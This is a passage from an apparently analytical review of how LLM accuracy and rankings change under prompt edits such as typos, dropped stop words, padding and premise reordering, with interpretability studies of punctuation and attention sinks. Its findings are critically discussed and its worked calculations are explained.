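In their summary results, Romanou and colleagues report only the drop from the worst edit in each group. For Claude, the worst word-level edit is runs of spaces, which causes a drop of 6.49 points, while the average over all six word-level edits is 3.2 points. For GPT-5, the corresponding word-level figures are 9.3 and 5.5. The difference is largest for Llama 3.1 8B with padding, where the worst edit causes a drop of 21.6 points and the average over the three padding edits is 9.5.

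The worst case is most useful to a developer who must guard against any stray character, while the average shows how much a typical untidy prompt lowers performance. The worst case, like the spread, tends to grow with the number of edits tested. The word-level group has six edits and padding has three, so the summary figures make word-level edits look somewhat more damaging by comparison.

The confidence intervals are wide. Romanou and colleagues recalculated each result 10,000 times, each time drawing six benchmarks at random from their six, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for Claude's worst word-level drop runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points, for GPT-5's from 4.1 to 17.2, and for Llama 3.1 8B's loss to padding from 15 to 28. The intervals reflect how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. They support the claim that word-level edits reduce accuracy, but not a precise ranking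 of the models by sensitivity. Because all the models answered the same questions, a direct test of the difference between two models could be more conclusive than comparing their intervals, but the paper does not include one.

A smaller test on Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model used 12 of the edits and three of the benchmarks. The worst word-level edits lowered these models' scores by 2.8 to 6.0 points, and the worst padding lowered them by 8.0 to 17.7. This suggests that small models outside the Llama and Qwen families are also sensitive to padding.

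### Changes in ranking

A benchmark can still rank models fairly if an edit lowers every score by the same amount. To see whether rankings held, Romanou and colleagues compared the order of the six open-weight models on each task before and after each edit. The order changed in 63% of cases.

They also measured the size of the changes with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models, then

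correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With six models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 210. If two adjacent models swap places, each moves by one rank, the sum of d² is 2, and the correlation is 0.94. If the leading model falls to fourth and the next three each move up one, the sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the correlation is 0.66.

| Perturbation | No worked examples | With worked examples |
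|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Words split | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Stop words dropped | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quotation-mark padding | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line-break padding | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Most of the word-level correlations correspond to a few swaps between models next to each other in the ranking. Padding changed the ranking more, because it greatly reduced some models' performance and barely affected others.

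The figure of 63% counts every change of order, including those between models that may be a fraction of a point apart on a single benchmark, where almost any disturbance can reverse them. The averages over all six benchmarks are much steadier. Without worked examples, none of the six word-level edits changes the order of the six models' average scores. Quotation marks and spaces used as padding each reverse a pair of Qwen models, and four of the rewording edits reverse Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose original averages were 1.7 points apart. So a missing stop word is unlikely to mislead someone who compares averages over several benchmarks, but a single benchmark is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. Kostić and colleagues likewise found that rankings became unstable on complex tasks.

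### Stronger and combined edits

Real messages often contain several kinds of untidiness at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions with the edits applied in pairs. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either edit did alone. A second edit rarely offset the harm of the first.

The order of the edits also mattered. The paper does not explain why, but one possible reason is that the first edit can change the effect of the second. For example, dropping stop words first turns "the patient" into "patient", but merging words first turns it into "thepatient", and the stop-word filter then no longer removes "the".

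In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew. Extra spaces or line breaks at the ends of the prompt had a small and irregular effect, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper losses. The paired test covers only one fairly small model on one benchmark, so its 45 points may not be typical. But it suggests that testing one edit at a time can underestimate the effect of a messy prompt.

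### Copied noise in code

Multiple-choice questions need only a letter in reply, so Romanou and colleagues also tested models on two benchmarks that require longer answers. In HumanEval, a model completes short programs, and in GSM8K, it solves arithmetic word problems written for schoolchildren. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the edits in each group.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation |
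|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, HumanEval | 37.2 | 0.9 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval | 47.6 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K | 65.1 | 50.2 | 20.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 53.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 65.6 |

Word-level edits reduced scores on code to almost zero because the models copied the noise into their answers. After an edit that split words, one model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The logic is right, but the line can't run because a space inside a name splits it into two names.

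This is a real hazard for anyone who pastes damaged code into a prompt, but it is doubtful evidence of sensitivity to harmless changes. The edit is harmless only to a human reader, because in a programming language the spelling of a name is part of the meaning. A model that keeps the names it was given does what a programmer would normally want. The test would be fairer if it changed only the English description of the task.

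The arithmetic results are harder to explain. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 44.6 points but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5, and the augmented prompts raised Llama's score by 11.8. The starting scores also look low. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, report 69.8% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the Llama model that scored 53.8% in Brittlebench. It seems likely that the Brittlebench marking program missed some correct answers because of their form, and that adding text to the prompt changed how often this happened.

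### Splitting the variance

The accuracy drop can hide changes in a model's answers, because right answers that become wrong are offset by wrong answers that become right. Romanou and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, which uses the results for every version of every question.

Let Y be 1 if the model answers a particular version of an item correctly, and 0 if it does not. Let p be the share of that item's versions that the model gets right, and m the average of Y over all items and versions. The distance between one result and the overall average can then be written as a sum:

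Y − m = (p − m) + (Y − p)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all items and versions gives the total variance on the left. On the right, the square produces a cross term, 2 × (p − m) × (Y − p). For any one item, p − m is the same in every version, and the values of Y − p add up to zero because p is their average. The cross term therefore disappears, which leaves

total variance = average of (p − m)² + average of (Y − p)²

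The average of (p − m)² is the item variance, which is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. The average of (Y − p)² is the prompt variance, which comes from differences between versions of the same question. Because Y can only be 0 or 1, the prompt variance for one item is p × (1 − p). This is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong on the item, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model gets half the versions right.

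The brittleness score is the share of the total that lies between versions of the same item:

brittleness score = prompt variance / (item variance + prompt variance)

Suppose a model answers four items, each in five versions, and gets 5, 0, 4 and 2 versions right. It answers 11 of the 20 correctly, so m is 0.55.

| Item | Versions right | p | (p − m)² | p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
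| B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.24 |
| Average | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.1475 | 0.10 |

The item variance is 0.1475, the prompt variance is 0.10, and the brittleness score is 0.10 / 0.2475, or about 0.40. All the prompt variance comes from items C and D, since the model's result on A and B never changes.

If someone draws two versions of an item at random, with the same version allowed twice, the chance that the model gets exactly one of them right is twice the prompt variance. Here that chance is 20%.

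### Brittleness scores of models and benchmarks

Romanou and colleagues calculate a model's score by adding up its prompt variance over the six benchmarks and dividing by the sum of its total variance. The score was around one half for most of the open-weight models, large and small, and above one quarter for the commercial ones. If a model is right 65% of the time, a score of one half means that, given two random versions of the same question, it would get one right and the other wrong in about 23% of cases. That is a lot of instability for models whose average accuracy often fell by only a few points. Some of it may come from random variation between runs rather than from the edits, because each model answered each version only once and the score counts any such variation as prompt variance.

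The brittleness score is the ratio of prompt variance to total variance, and it is easy to misread as a direct measure of how often a model changes its answers. Total variance depends on accuracy (m) and equals m × (1 − m). Suppose two models both have a prompt variance of 0.05. If one is right half the time, its total variance is 0.25 and its brittleness score is 0.20. If the other is right 90% of the time, its total variance is 0.09 and its score is 0.56. The more accurate model's score is almost three times as high, although the two models' answers are equally unstable. For most purposes, reporting the prompt variance alongside the ratio would be more informative.

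The same calculation works for a whole benchmark, using the summed variances of all the models tested on it. Prompt variance made up more than half of the total on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on the other four. Romanou and colleagues interpret the high brittleness scores as a sign of saturation, meaning that many models are now about equally capable on the material and differ mainly in how they handle the wording. This is plausible for MMLU, which is old and fairly easy by current standards. GPQA's high score may instead come from questions that are too hard. A model that can't answer a question and guesses again on each version will be right on some versions and wrong on others, so its score will be close to 1.

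The score also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. It would rise if the edits were harsher, so Romanou and colleagues say that scores are comparable only between models that faced the same edits. Other researchers often write their own code for an edit, and Tran argues that small differences in this code make robustness figures from separate studies hard to compare. The *perturber* catalogue is meant to solve this by giving each edit a fixed definition.

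### Models released in 2026

Brittlebench includes no models released in 2026, and there appear to be no published results from the full suite for any 2026 model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures are a poor guide to how such models perform as people now use them. In a separate test, letting Claude reason before it answered reduced its losses only slightly. Two other studies include newer models, but they use different edits and questions.

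Zhu and colleagues tested a much lighter typing error than Brittlebench did, replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 10% of the words. They averaged the results over GSM8K and three benchmarks of reading and everyday reasoning. GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, so reasoning did not prevent the drop and may have made it larger. The samples for the commercial models contained only 100 questions, however, so the difference between the two modes could be partly due to chance. Swapping two adjacent letters lowered the score less, by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 with it.

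These losses are surprisingly large for such light noise. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points in this test, compared with 9.3 in Brittlebench, where typos affected five times as many words. Different questions may account for much of the gap, and the treatment of numbers may also contribute. Brittlebench protects equations from typos, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers caused most of the failures on GSM8K. If a typo turns 48 into 49, the right answer changes too, so a different answer should not count as the model's error.

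The closest evidence on how newer models handle missing stop words comes from *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026). *CAVEWOMAN* tested the popular advice to save money by writing prompts in clipped, ungrammatical English, since companies charge by the token. The mildest filter removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs such as "should" from the questions. The eight models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Accuracy fell with this filter and collapsed with harsher ones that kept only nouns and numbers. Even the mildest filter can remove important information, because prepositions and conjunctions often show how the facts in a question are related.

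The clipped questions usually didn't save money either. Adeyemi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question but wrote 18 more in reply. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so the average bill rose by 15%. The bill rose by 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only the older GPT-4o became slightly cheaper.

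## What punctuation and stop words do inside the model

Every model in Brittlebench lost accuracy without stop words, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that missing information may explain some of the loss. But models also lose accuracy when the missing words and punctuation seem to add no information.

Researchers have suggested three reasons why deleting punctuation or stop words can harm a model's performance. The model may use these tokens to store a summary of the text so far, which is lost when they are deleted. The edited text may contain sequences of tokens that were rare in training. Or the edit may cause harm because it moves every later token to a new position. An ordinary deletion does all three at once. For example, deleting the comma from "chest pain, sweating" removes a token that might hold information, puts "sweating" in an unusual context, and moves the rest of the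 question one position earlier.

### Reconstructing the earlier text from one token

The full stop after "nausea" in the nurse's question means very little by itself, but attention lets the model build its representation of the full stop from everything before it, including the symptoms. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the earlier text such a representation contains.

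1. They run a text through the model and record the representation of one token at every layer.
2. A small network merges these records into a single list of numbers, e.
3. A second copy of the model receives only e and tries to reproduce the text that came before the token. The researchers train this copy and the small network together on stories, textbook-style passages and code.
4. The token's score is the error of the reconstruction:

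C = −log P(preceding text | e)

A low score means the token carries a lot of context. Suppose three tokens came before it, and the copy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.1, and the score C is 2.3. If the copy instead gives each a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.001 and C is 6.9.

On random fragments of Wikipedia, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in every model examined, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Prepositions also scored low, while nouns had some of the highest scores. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these apparently minor tokens to collect the meaning of a passage.

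The scores show that the information is present in the representation, but they don't show that the model later retrieves it from there. "The" might carry a lot of context simply because almost any noun can follow it, so predicting the next word depends on the topic of the passage, whereas the token after "electrocardio" is nearly certain. Determiners would then score well even if no later token used the information in their representations.

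Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that a single linear formula approximates the change between layers more accurately for tokens rich in context. The correlation, which they call strong, ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across 13 models and was lowest in Llama 3 8B.

### Deleting the tokens

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether the tokens matter for answers by removing them from two benchmarks, MMLU and the version of BABILong with about 4,000 tokens. BABILong hides a few short facts in a long stretch of text from books and asks a question about them. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The table shows the accuracy drop in points, calculated from their published scores.

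| Deleted | MMLU, average | MMLU, range | BABILong, average | BABILong, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 5.3 | 3.0 to 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Stop words and punctuation | 6.2 | 4.0 to 7.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Articles only | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Tokens chosen by GPT-4o | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

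Punctuation mattered more in the long texts than in the short questions. This could be because models store summaries of the text at punctuation marks, and there is more to summarise in 4,000 tokens. It could also be because a short fact is harder to find when no full stop separates it from the surrounding novel.

The results for articles fit poorly with the storage explanation. Determiners had some of the best reconstruction scores, and articles are the most common determiners, yet removing "a", "an" and "the" reduced performance only slightly, and made no real difference for Llama 3 8B on BABILong. Other stop words, such as "not" or "before", can change what a question means, which may be why deleting all stop words did more harm. The paper's abstract also lists commas among the tokens that matter most, but none of the experiments removed commas alone.

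For the last row of the table, Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to avoid losing meaning by telling GPT-4o to delete stop words and punctuation only where this left the meaning unchanged. But they also told it to remove those that contributed least if deleting all of them would change the meaning, so some useful words may have gone too. On BABILong, Mistral and Qwen did worse after GPT-4o's selective deletions than after the deletion of every stop word and punctuation mark. A milder edit should not do more damage, but GPT-4o had to reproduce thousands of tokens to make its deletions and may have altered or omitted something else.

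The experiment most needs a comparison in which the researchers delete an equal number of other tokens. Without it, the losses show that these models do worse on text with missing tokens, but not that those tokens had a special role in storing information.

### Erasing and swapping full stops

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the models' representations of the text rather than the text itself. They took GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion), and trained each further on RuleTaker, a set of short logic puzzles whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown", until it got at least 93% right.

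One experiment set some tokens' representations to zero at the output of a single layer, then let the later layers run as usual. Punctuation counts as necessary at that layer if erasing the full stops and the question mark ruins the answers, and as sufficient if the model still answers correctly when everything else is erased. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was both only in the first of 24 layers. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

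Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient throughout the last five layers. In the published examples, the question mark is the last token of the puzzle, and a model normally produces its answer from the last token of the prompt, so any token in that position would probably have been just as important. The result for full stops is more informative, because they were necessary in GPT-2's first five layers, when the model was still processing the facts, although they were not sufficient there.

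Erasure is a crude tool because a row of zeros is unlike anything the model processed in training, and one result suggests that this matters. When Chauhan and colleagues erased the full stops at one of GPT-2's early layers, the model did well if they kept the question mark and one in 15 of the other tokens, but did worse as they kept more of the others. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark, but it is still strange that keeping more of the original information produces worse answers.

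Their swapping experiment avoids this problem. For example, one prompt begins "Dave is nice." and another begins "Ben is purple." The researchers copied the representation of the first full stop from the second prompt into the first, then asked the model whether Ben was purple. If it answered as if it had read the second prompt, the full stop's representation must have contained that fact. In DeepSeek, this happened in a little over 20% of cases in most layers, but in about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer.

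Chauhan and colleagues then swapped the words of the opening sentence without its full stop. This had a strong effect in the earliest layers and much less later. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the decline coincided with the peak in the full stop's effect, so in these two models a fact seems to move from the words of a sentence to the full stop during the first few layers. This is the best evidence for the storage explanation, and it agrees with an earlier experiment on sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports changing the information held at commas while keeping the model's attention fixed, so that the model could not attend elsewhere instead. The summary at the commas mattered about as much as the words it summarised.

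A full stop can hold a summary, but some information stays at the original words, and later layers may still use it. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the representation of "nice" in a rule such as "All blue things are nice", at least about 40% of the answers matched the replacement, whichever layer they chose.

It is unclear why Gemma behaved so differently. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models able to read longer prompts rely less on punctuation. They describe Gemma as having the longest prompt limit of the three, but their own comparison lists 8,000 tokens for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek. They also trained the models differently, updating all of GPT-2's parameters but only a small added set in the other two. Because the experiment covers only three small models that differ in so many ways, it can show that some models store information at punctuation, but not how common this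 is.

### Attention sinks

The amount of attention a comma receives doesn't show whether it stores information, because a token can receive attention without holding anything useful. The attention mechanism consists of many parallel units, called heads, and each head divides a fixed total of attention among the available tokens. When a head has nothing useful to fetch, it must still put its attention somewhere, often on an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention although it has little content.

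The usual sink is the first token of the prompt. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also counts strong delimiters and words with little meaning as sinks, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "the", "is" and "of". These are largely the same tokens that scored well in the reconstruction test. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the similarity between delimiters and the first token to the early layers. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in several attention heads full stops and line breaks come to behave as if they had none either.

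A punctuation token may both act as an attention sink and store a summary of earlier text, though these roles seem to conflict because an isolated token would be a poor place to keep a summary. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can be a local sink but often also gathers context from the tokens before it. The role can also depend on the layer. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers, where the main sink loses strength.

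Sinks also make the erasure experiment harder to interpret. When Chauhan and colleagues erased everything except punctuation, they presumably erased the first token too. A model that depends heavily on that token as a sink could fail for this reason, even if its full stops held all the facts. This is less of a problem for the deletion tests on MMLU and BABILong, because every prompt still had a first token.

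### Typing errors and shuffled words, layer by layer

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces other kinds of edit through the layers of four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers took 300 Wikipedia passages and applied six edits, including typing errors, synonyms, random token replacement and shuffling within a stretch of text. None of the edits removed punctuation or stop words, so the study is relevant to the effects of unfamiliar sequences and shifted positions rather than to whether models store information at punctuation and stop words.

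At a rate of 5%, typing errors changed GPT-2's continuation of the text by 51%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other. Synonyms changed it by 13% and shuffling by 11%. Typing errors had a larger effect than synonyms partly because their rate applies to each character rather than each word. A five-letter word therefore has a 23% chance of containing at least one typing error.

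Chan and colleagues compared the representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, let X be the table of representations for the clean text, with one row per token, and let Y be the corresponding table for the edited text. Both tables are centred so that every column averages zero.

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables have the same structure and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common. Similarity generally fell as the edits became heavier. It was lowest for typing errors and random characters and stayed fairly high for shuffling.

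CKA compares the tables row by row. A typing error often splits one word into several tokens, so the fortieth row of the edited table may describe a different word from the fortieth row of the clean one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the low similarity after typing errors reflects both this mismatch and a real change in representation, so the result can't show whether rare tokens or shifted positions lower the similarity. Shuffling and token replacement keep the token count the same, so their results are easier to interpret.

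For those two edits, the researchers also tested which attention heads pass the damage on. They ran GPT-2 on the edited text, replaced the output of one head with its output on the clean text, and measured the recovery:

recovery = (patched error − edited error) / (clean error − edited error) × 100

If the error is 4.0 on the clean text and 8.5 on the edited text, and restoring a head lowers the latter to 8.05, the recovery is 10%. Restoring a head helped more if the head tended to copy tokens, which means making the tokens it attends to more likely in the output. For token replacement, the rank correlation between copying and recovery was 0.74. This suggests that copying heads carry wrong tokens into the prediction. But restoring a head shows only that the particular head matters. The link to copying is a correlation across GPT-2's 144 heads, and Chan and colleagues accept that heads with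 a strong influence in general could also produce it.

### Signals of truth in unfamiliar text

When a model gets a misspelled question wrong, the spelling mistakes may have weakened its internal representation of the facts, or they may have interfered only with producing the answer. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities with probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal representation whether a statement is true. They tested ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

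The researchers used statements such as simple facts about cities and animals, along with questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks, each paired with a right or wrong answer. They then altered the text by adding typos, inserting stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, translating it or negating it. For each kind of change, they trained a new probe on some of the altered statements and tested it on others. Otherwise, a probe might fail on misspelled text simply because it had been trained only on clean text.

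As a measure of familiarity, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The OLMo models' training data is public, so the researchers could check perplexity against how often word sequences appeared in it. Versions with more common word sequences had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

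The probes separated true and false statements less well as perplexity rose. For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple facts, their AUC started at 0.96 or higher (0.5 is chance) and fell as the edits got heavier. Asking the model directly whether each statement was correct gave the same pattern. The decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that the model normally answers correctly, so a correct benchmark answer doesn't show that the model's underlying knowledge is robust to such edits.

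It is harder to say which models are most affected. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a standardised slope. With a single predictor, a fully standardised slope can't go below −1, but theirs reaches −1.76 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B. They probably left perplexity in its original units. If so, a model whose perplexities cover a narrow range gets a steeper slope for the same loss of probe accuracy. This could be one reason the largest Llama looks the most fragile and Gemma 3 4B, with a slope of −0.07 on the simple facts, looks almost immune. The same problem affects the comparison of subjects. Professional medicine has the steepest decline of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it also has the lowest perplexity on the original text.

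The link with familiarity is a correlation and may not be causal, because typing errors make a text less familiar and also damage its words. Translation into French or Spanish did not fit the pattern, since it hardly changed perplexity but weakened the probes more than the other edits did. The probes also read only the last token of each statement, so they would miss knowledge encoded elsewhere. The punctuation test added marks, as often as every five characters, which is very different from a user leaving out a comma.

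### Telling the explanations apart

Deleting a token can't separate the three explanations, but other changes can.

| Change | Storage place lost or overwritten | Less familiar sequence | Later positions shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a comma or function word | yes | yes | yes |
| Replacing a function word with a neutral token | yes | yes | no |
| Swapping the representation of a full stop | yes | no | no |
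| Splitting the same text into unusual tokens | no | yes | usually |
| Adding padding before the text | no | at the start | yes |

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses the kind of replacement test in the second row to examine whether function words relay context along a text. It also replaces an equal number of content words for comparison. If function words do relay context, replacing them should do more harm over longer distances. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the damage was small and nearly the same at every distance. Replacing prepositions lowered the probability of the missing word by 2.8 points on average, articles by 2.2 and punctuation by 0.9, but none of the Llama results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the older OPT model, the damage varied much more with distance.

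The paper suggests this is because Llama's attention works with the distance between tokens, so the model has less need for function words as landmarks. DeepSeek and Gemma also use distances, while GPT-2, which depended most on punctuation in the erasure test, numbers positions from the start of the text. Storing information at punctuation may therefore be more typical of older designs, but DeepSeek's response to the swapped full stop shows that the newer design doesn't rule it out. However, *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) reports that removing selected words from the context could improve a model's predictions, which the researchers attributed to less overfitting, or learning of accidental patterns.

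*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested unfamiliar sequences more directly. It left the text unchanged but split it into tokens at random places, producing sequences the models had not seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance. For a model that normally scores 70%, that is a loss of 4.6 points, about as much as Claude Opus 4.5 lost without stop words in Brittlebench. Random splitting can disturb words throughout a prompt, whereas a missing comma affects one place, so rare sequences alone are unlikely to explain a large loss from a few small edits, at least in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this resilience varies greatly between languages, models and tasks.

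Tran's untested explanation, that padding does harm by shifting token positions, has the weakest support. Padding in front of a question moves all of the question's tokens by the same amount, so in a model that uses distances between tokens, the distances within the question stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B is such a model, and it lost far more accuracy to padding with quotation marks than to padding with spaces, so the kind of character must matter more than the shift. Deleting a comma changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of it, each by one token. The swap of "of" for "off" also showed that an answer can change when no token has moved.

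## The order of premises and phrases in reasoning problems

Unlike dropping a comma or a stop word, reordering removes nothing from the text, but it changes what a model has already read when it reaches each sentence. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that the order of premises in logic problems made a large difference to the models of the time, even though the same premises support the same conclusion in any order.

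### A deduction in and out of order

The four premises below appear first in the order a proof would use them and then shuffled. The question is whether the box is full.

| Line | Proof order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The box is red. | If the box is locked, it is full. |
| 2 | If the box is red, it is heavy. | If the box is red, it is heavy. |
| 3 | If the box is heavy, it is locked. | The box is red. |
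| 4 | If the box is locked, it is full. | If the box is heavy, it is locked. |

In proof order, a reader can draw a conclusion at every line: the box is red, so it is heavy, so it is locked, so it is full. The shuffled version opens with a rule about locked boxes, before anything shows that this box is locked. The reader can conclude that the box is heavy at line 3 and that it is locked at line 4, but then has to go back to line 1 to conclude that it is full.

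A model can use the first line of a problem when processing later lines, but with left-to-right attention, its representation of the first line can't reflect what follows. If the model must answer immediately, it has to complete the remaining steps within a fixed number of layers.

Writing out the steps removes much of this obstacle. Once the model has written "the box is locked", it can use both that sentence and the rule in line 1 to generate the next tokens. This lets it make three linked deductions one at a time. But it must still find the right rule for each deduction, and when the premises are shuffled, their order doesn't indicate which rule comes next.

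The results written in a model's chain of reasoning seem to matter more than their order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of reasoning that models had already written and asked for the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost no accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had no reasoning to draw on, its score on a mathematics competition fell to zero. However, a finished chain may already contain the answer, so this task is easier than reasoning from shuffled premises.

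### Logic puzzles with up to 12 rules

Chen and colleagues wrote their puzzles in nonsense words, such as "If wozz, then riff", so that the model could not use knowledge of the world to solve them. Each puzzle needed between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 puzzles for each number of rules, and the conclusion always followed from the rules. The model had to write a proof that identified the fact or rule behind each step, and the proof counted as correct only if every step was valid.

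To describe how far an order was from the proof, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of rules in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for proof order, −1 for its reverse and close to 0 for a random order. In the shuffled box example, the rules about red and heavy boxes are in proof order, but the rule about locked boxes comes before both instead of after. One pair of rules is in order and two are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

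The table shows the percentage of valid proofs for puzzles that needed 12 rules.

| Tau | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| −1 (reverse) | 84.0 | 57.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were in proof order. The effect depended heavily on the number of rules. With only 4 rules, GPT-4-turbo scored 99.0% in proof order and 98.8% when the rules were shuffled.

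Accuracy did not always fall as the rules moved further from proof order. PaLM 2-L did worst on the exact reverse, but GPT-4-turbo did better on the reverse than on a half-sorted list. The difference was clearer with five irrelevant rules added, when GPT-4-turbo scored 72.5% on reversed rules and 49.5% at a tau of 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reversed list suits backward chaining, in which the solver starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that would prove it.

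The most common error was usually an invented fact. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when they had not yet proved the next rule's condition, they often asserted it anyway. Invented facts caused 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs to fail when the rules were in proof order and 30.0% when they were in reverse order. The weaker models also more often answered, wrongly, that the conclusion could not be proved. GPT-3.5-turbo did this in 24.5% of cases in proof order and 55.0% in random order.

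Left-to-right reading can only be part of the explanation. The models in this test wrote out their steps, and the published prompts put the facts after all the rules, even in proof order, so a model always reads the rules before the starting facts. The orderings differ in whether each rule follows the one that supplies its condition. The errors appear later, when the model selects the next rule to apply, and they could also come from a habit learned from training texts that present arguments in order. Chen and colleagues mention both possibilities but test neither.

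They did rule out another explanation, that models overlook material in the middle of a prompt. They placed the needed rules at the beginning, middle or end of a list that also contained ten irrelevant rules. With 8 needed rules, PaLM 2-L scored 67% to 68% when those rules were in proof order and about 45% when they were shuffled, wherever they were in the list.

Chen and colleagues say that premise order affects people much less than it affects language models, but their evidence for this comparison is weaker. They cite a 1997 experiment in which order did not affect the simple kind of inference used in these puzzles. That experiment varied whether a fact came before or after a rule. The paper reports no test of people on 12 shuffled rules, which anyone would probably find hard without pen and paper.

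### Reordered school mathematics

For a more natural test, Chen and colleagues created R-GSM from 220 problems in the GSM8K benchmark. They took problems with at least five sentences, left the final question in place and reordered the other sentences, changing the wording slightly to keep the grammar correct. They excluded problems that could not be reordered without changing the answer.

The last two columns of the table are counts of flips, calculated from the published percentages.

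| Model | Original | Reordered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
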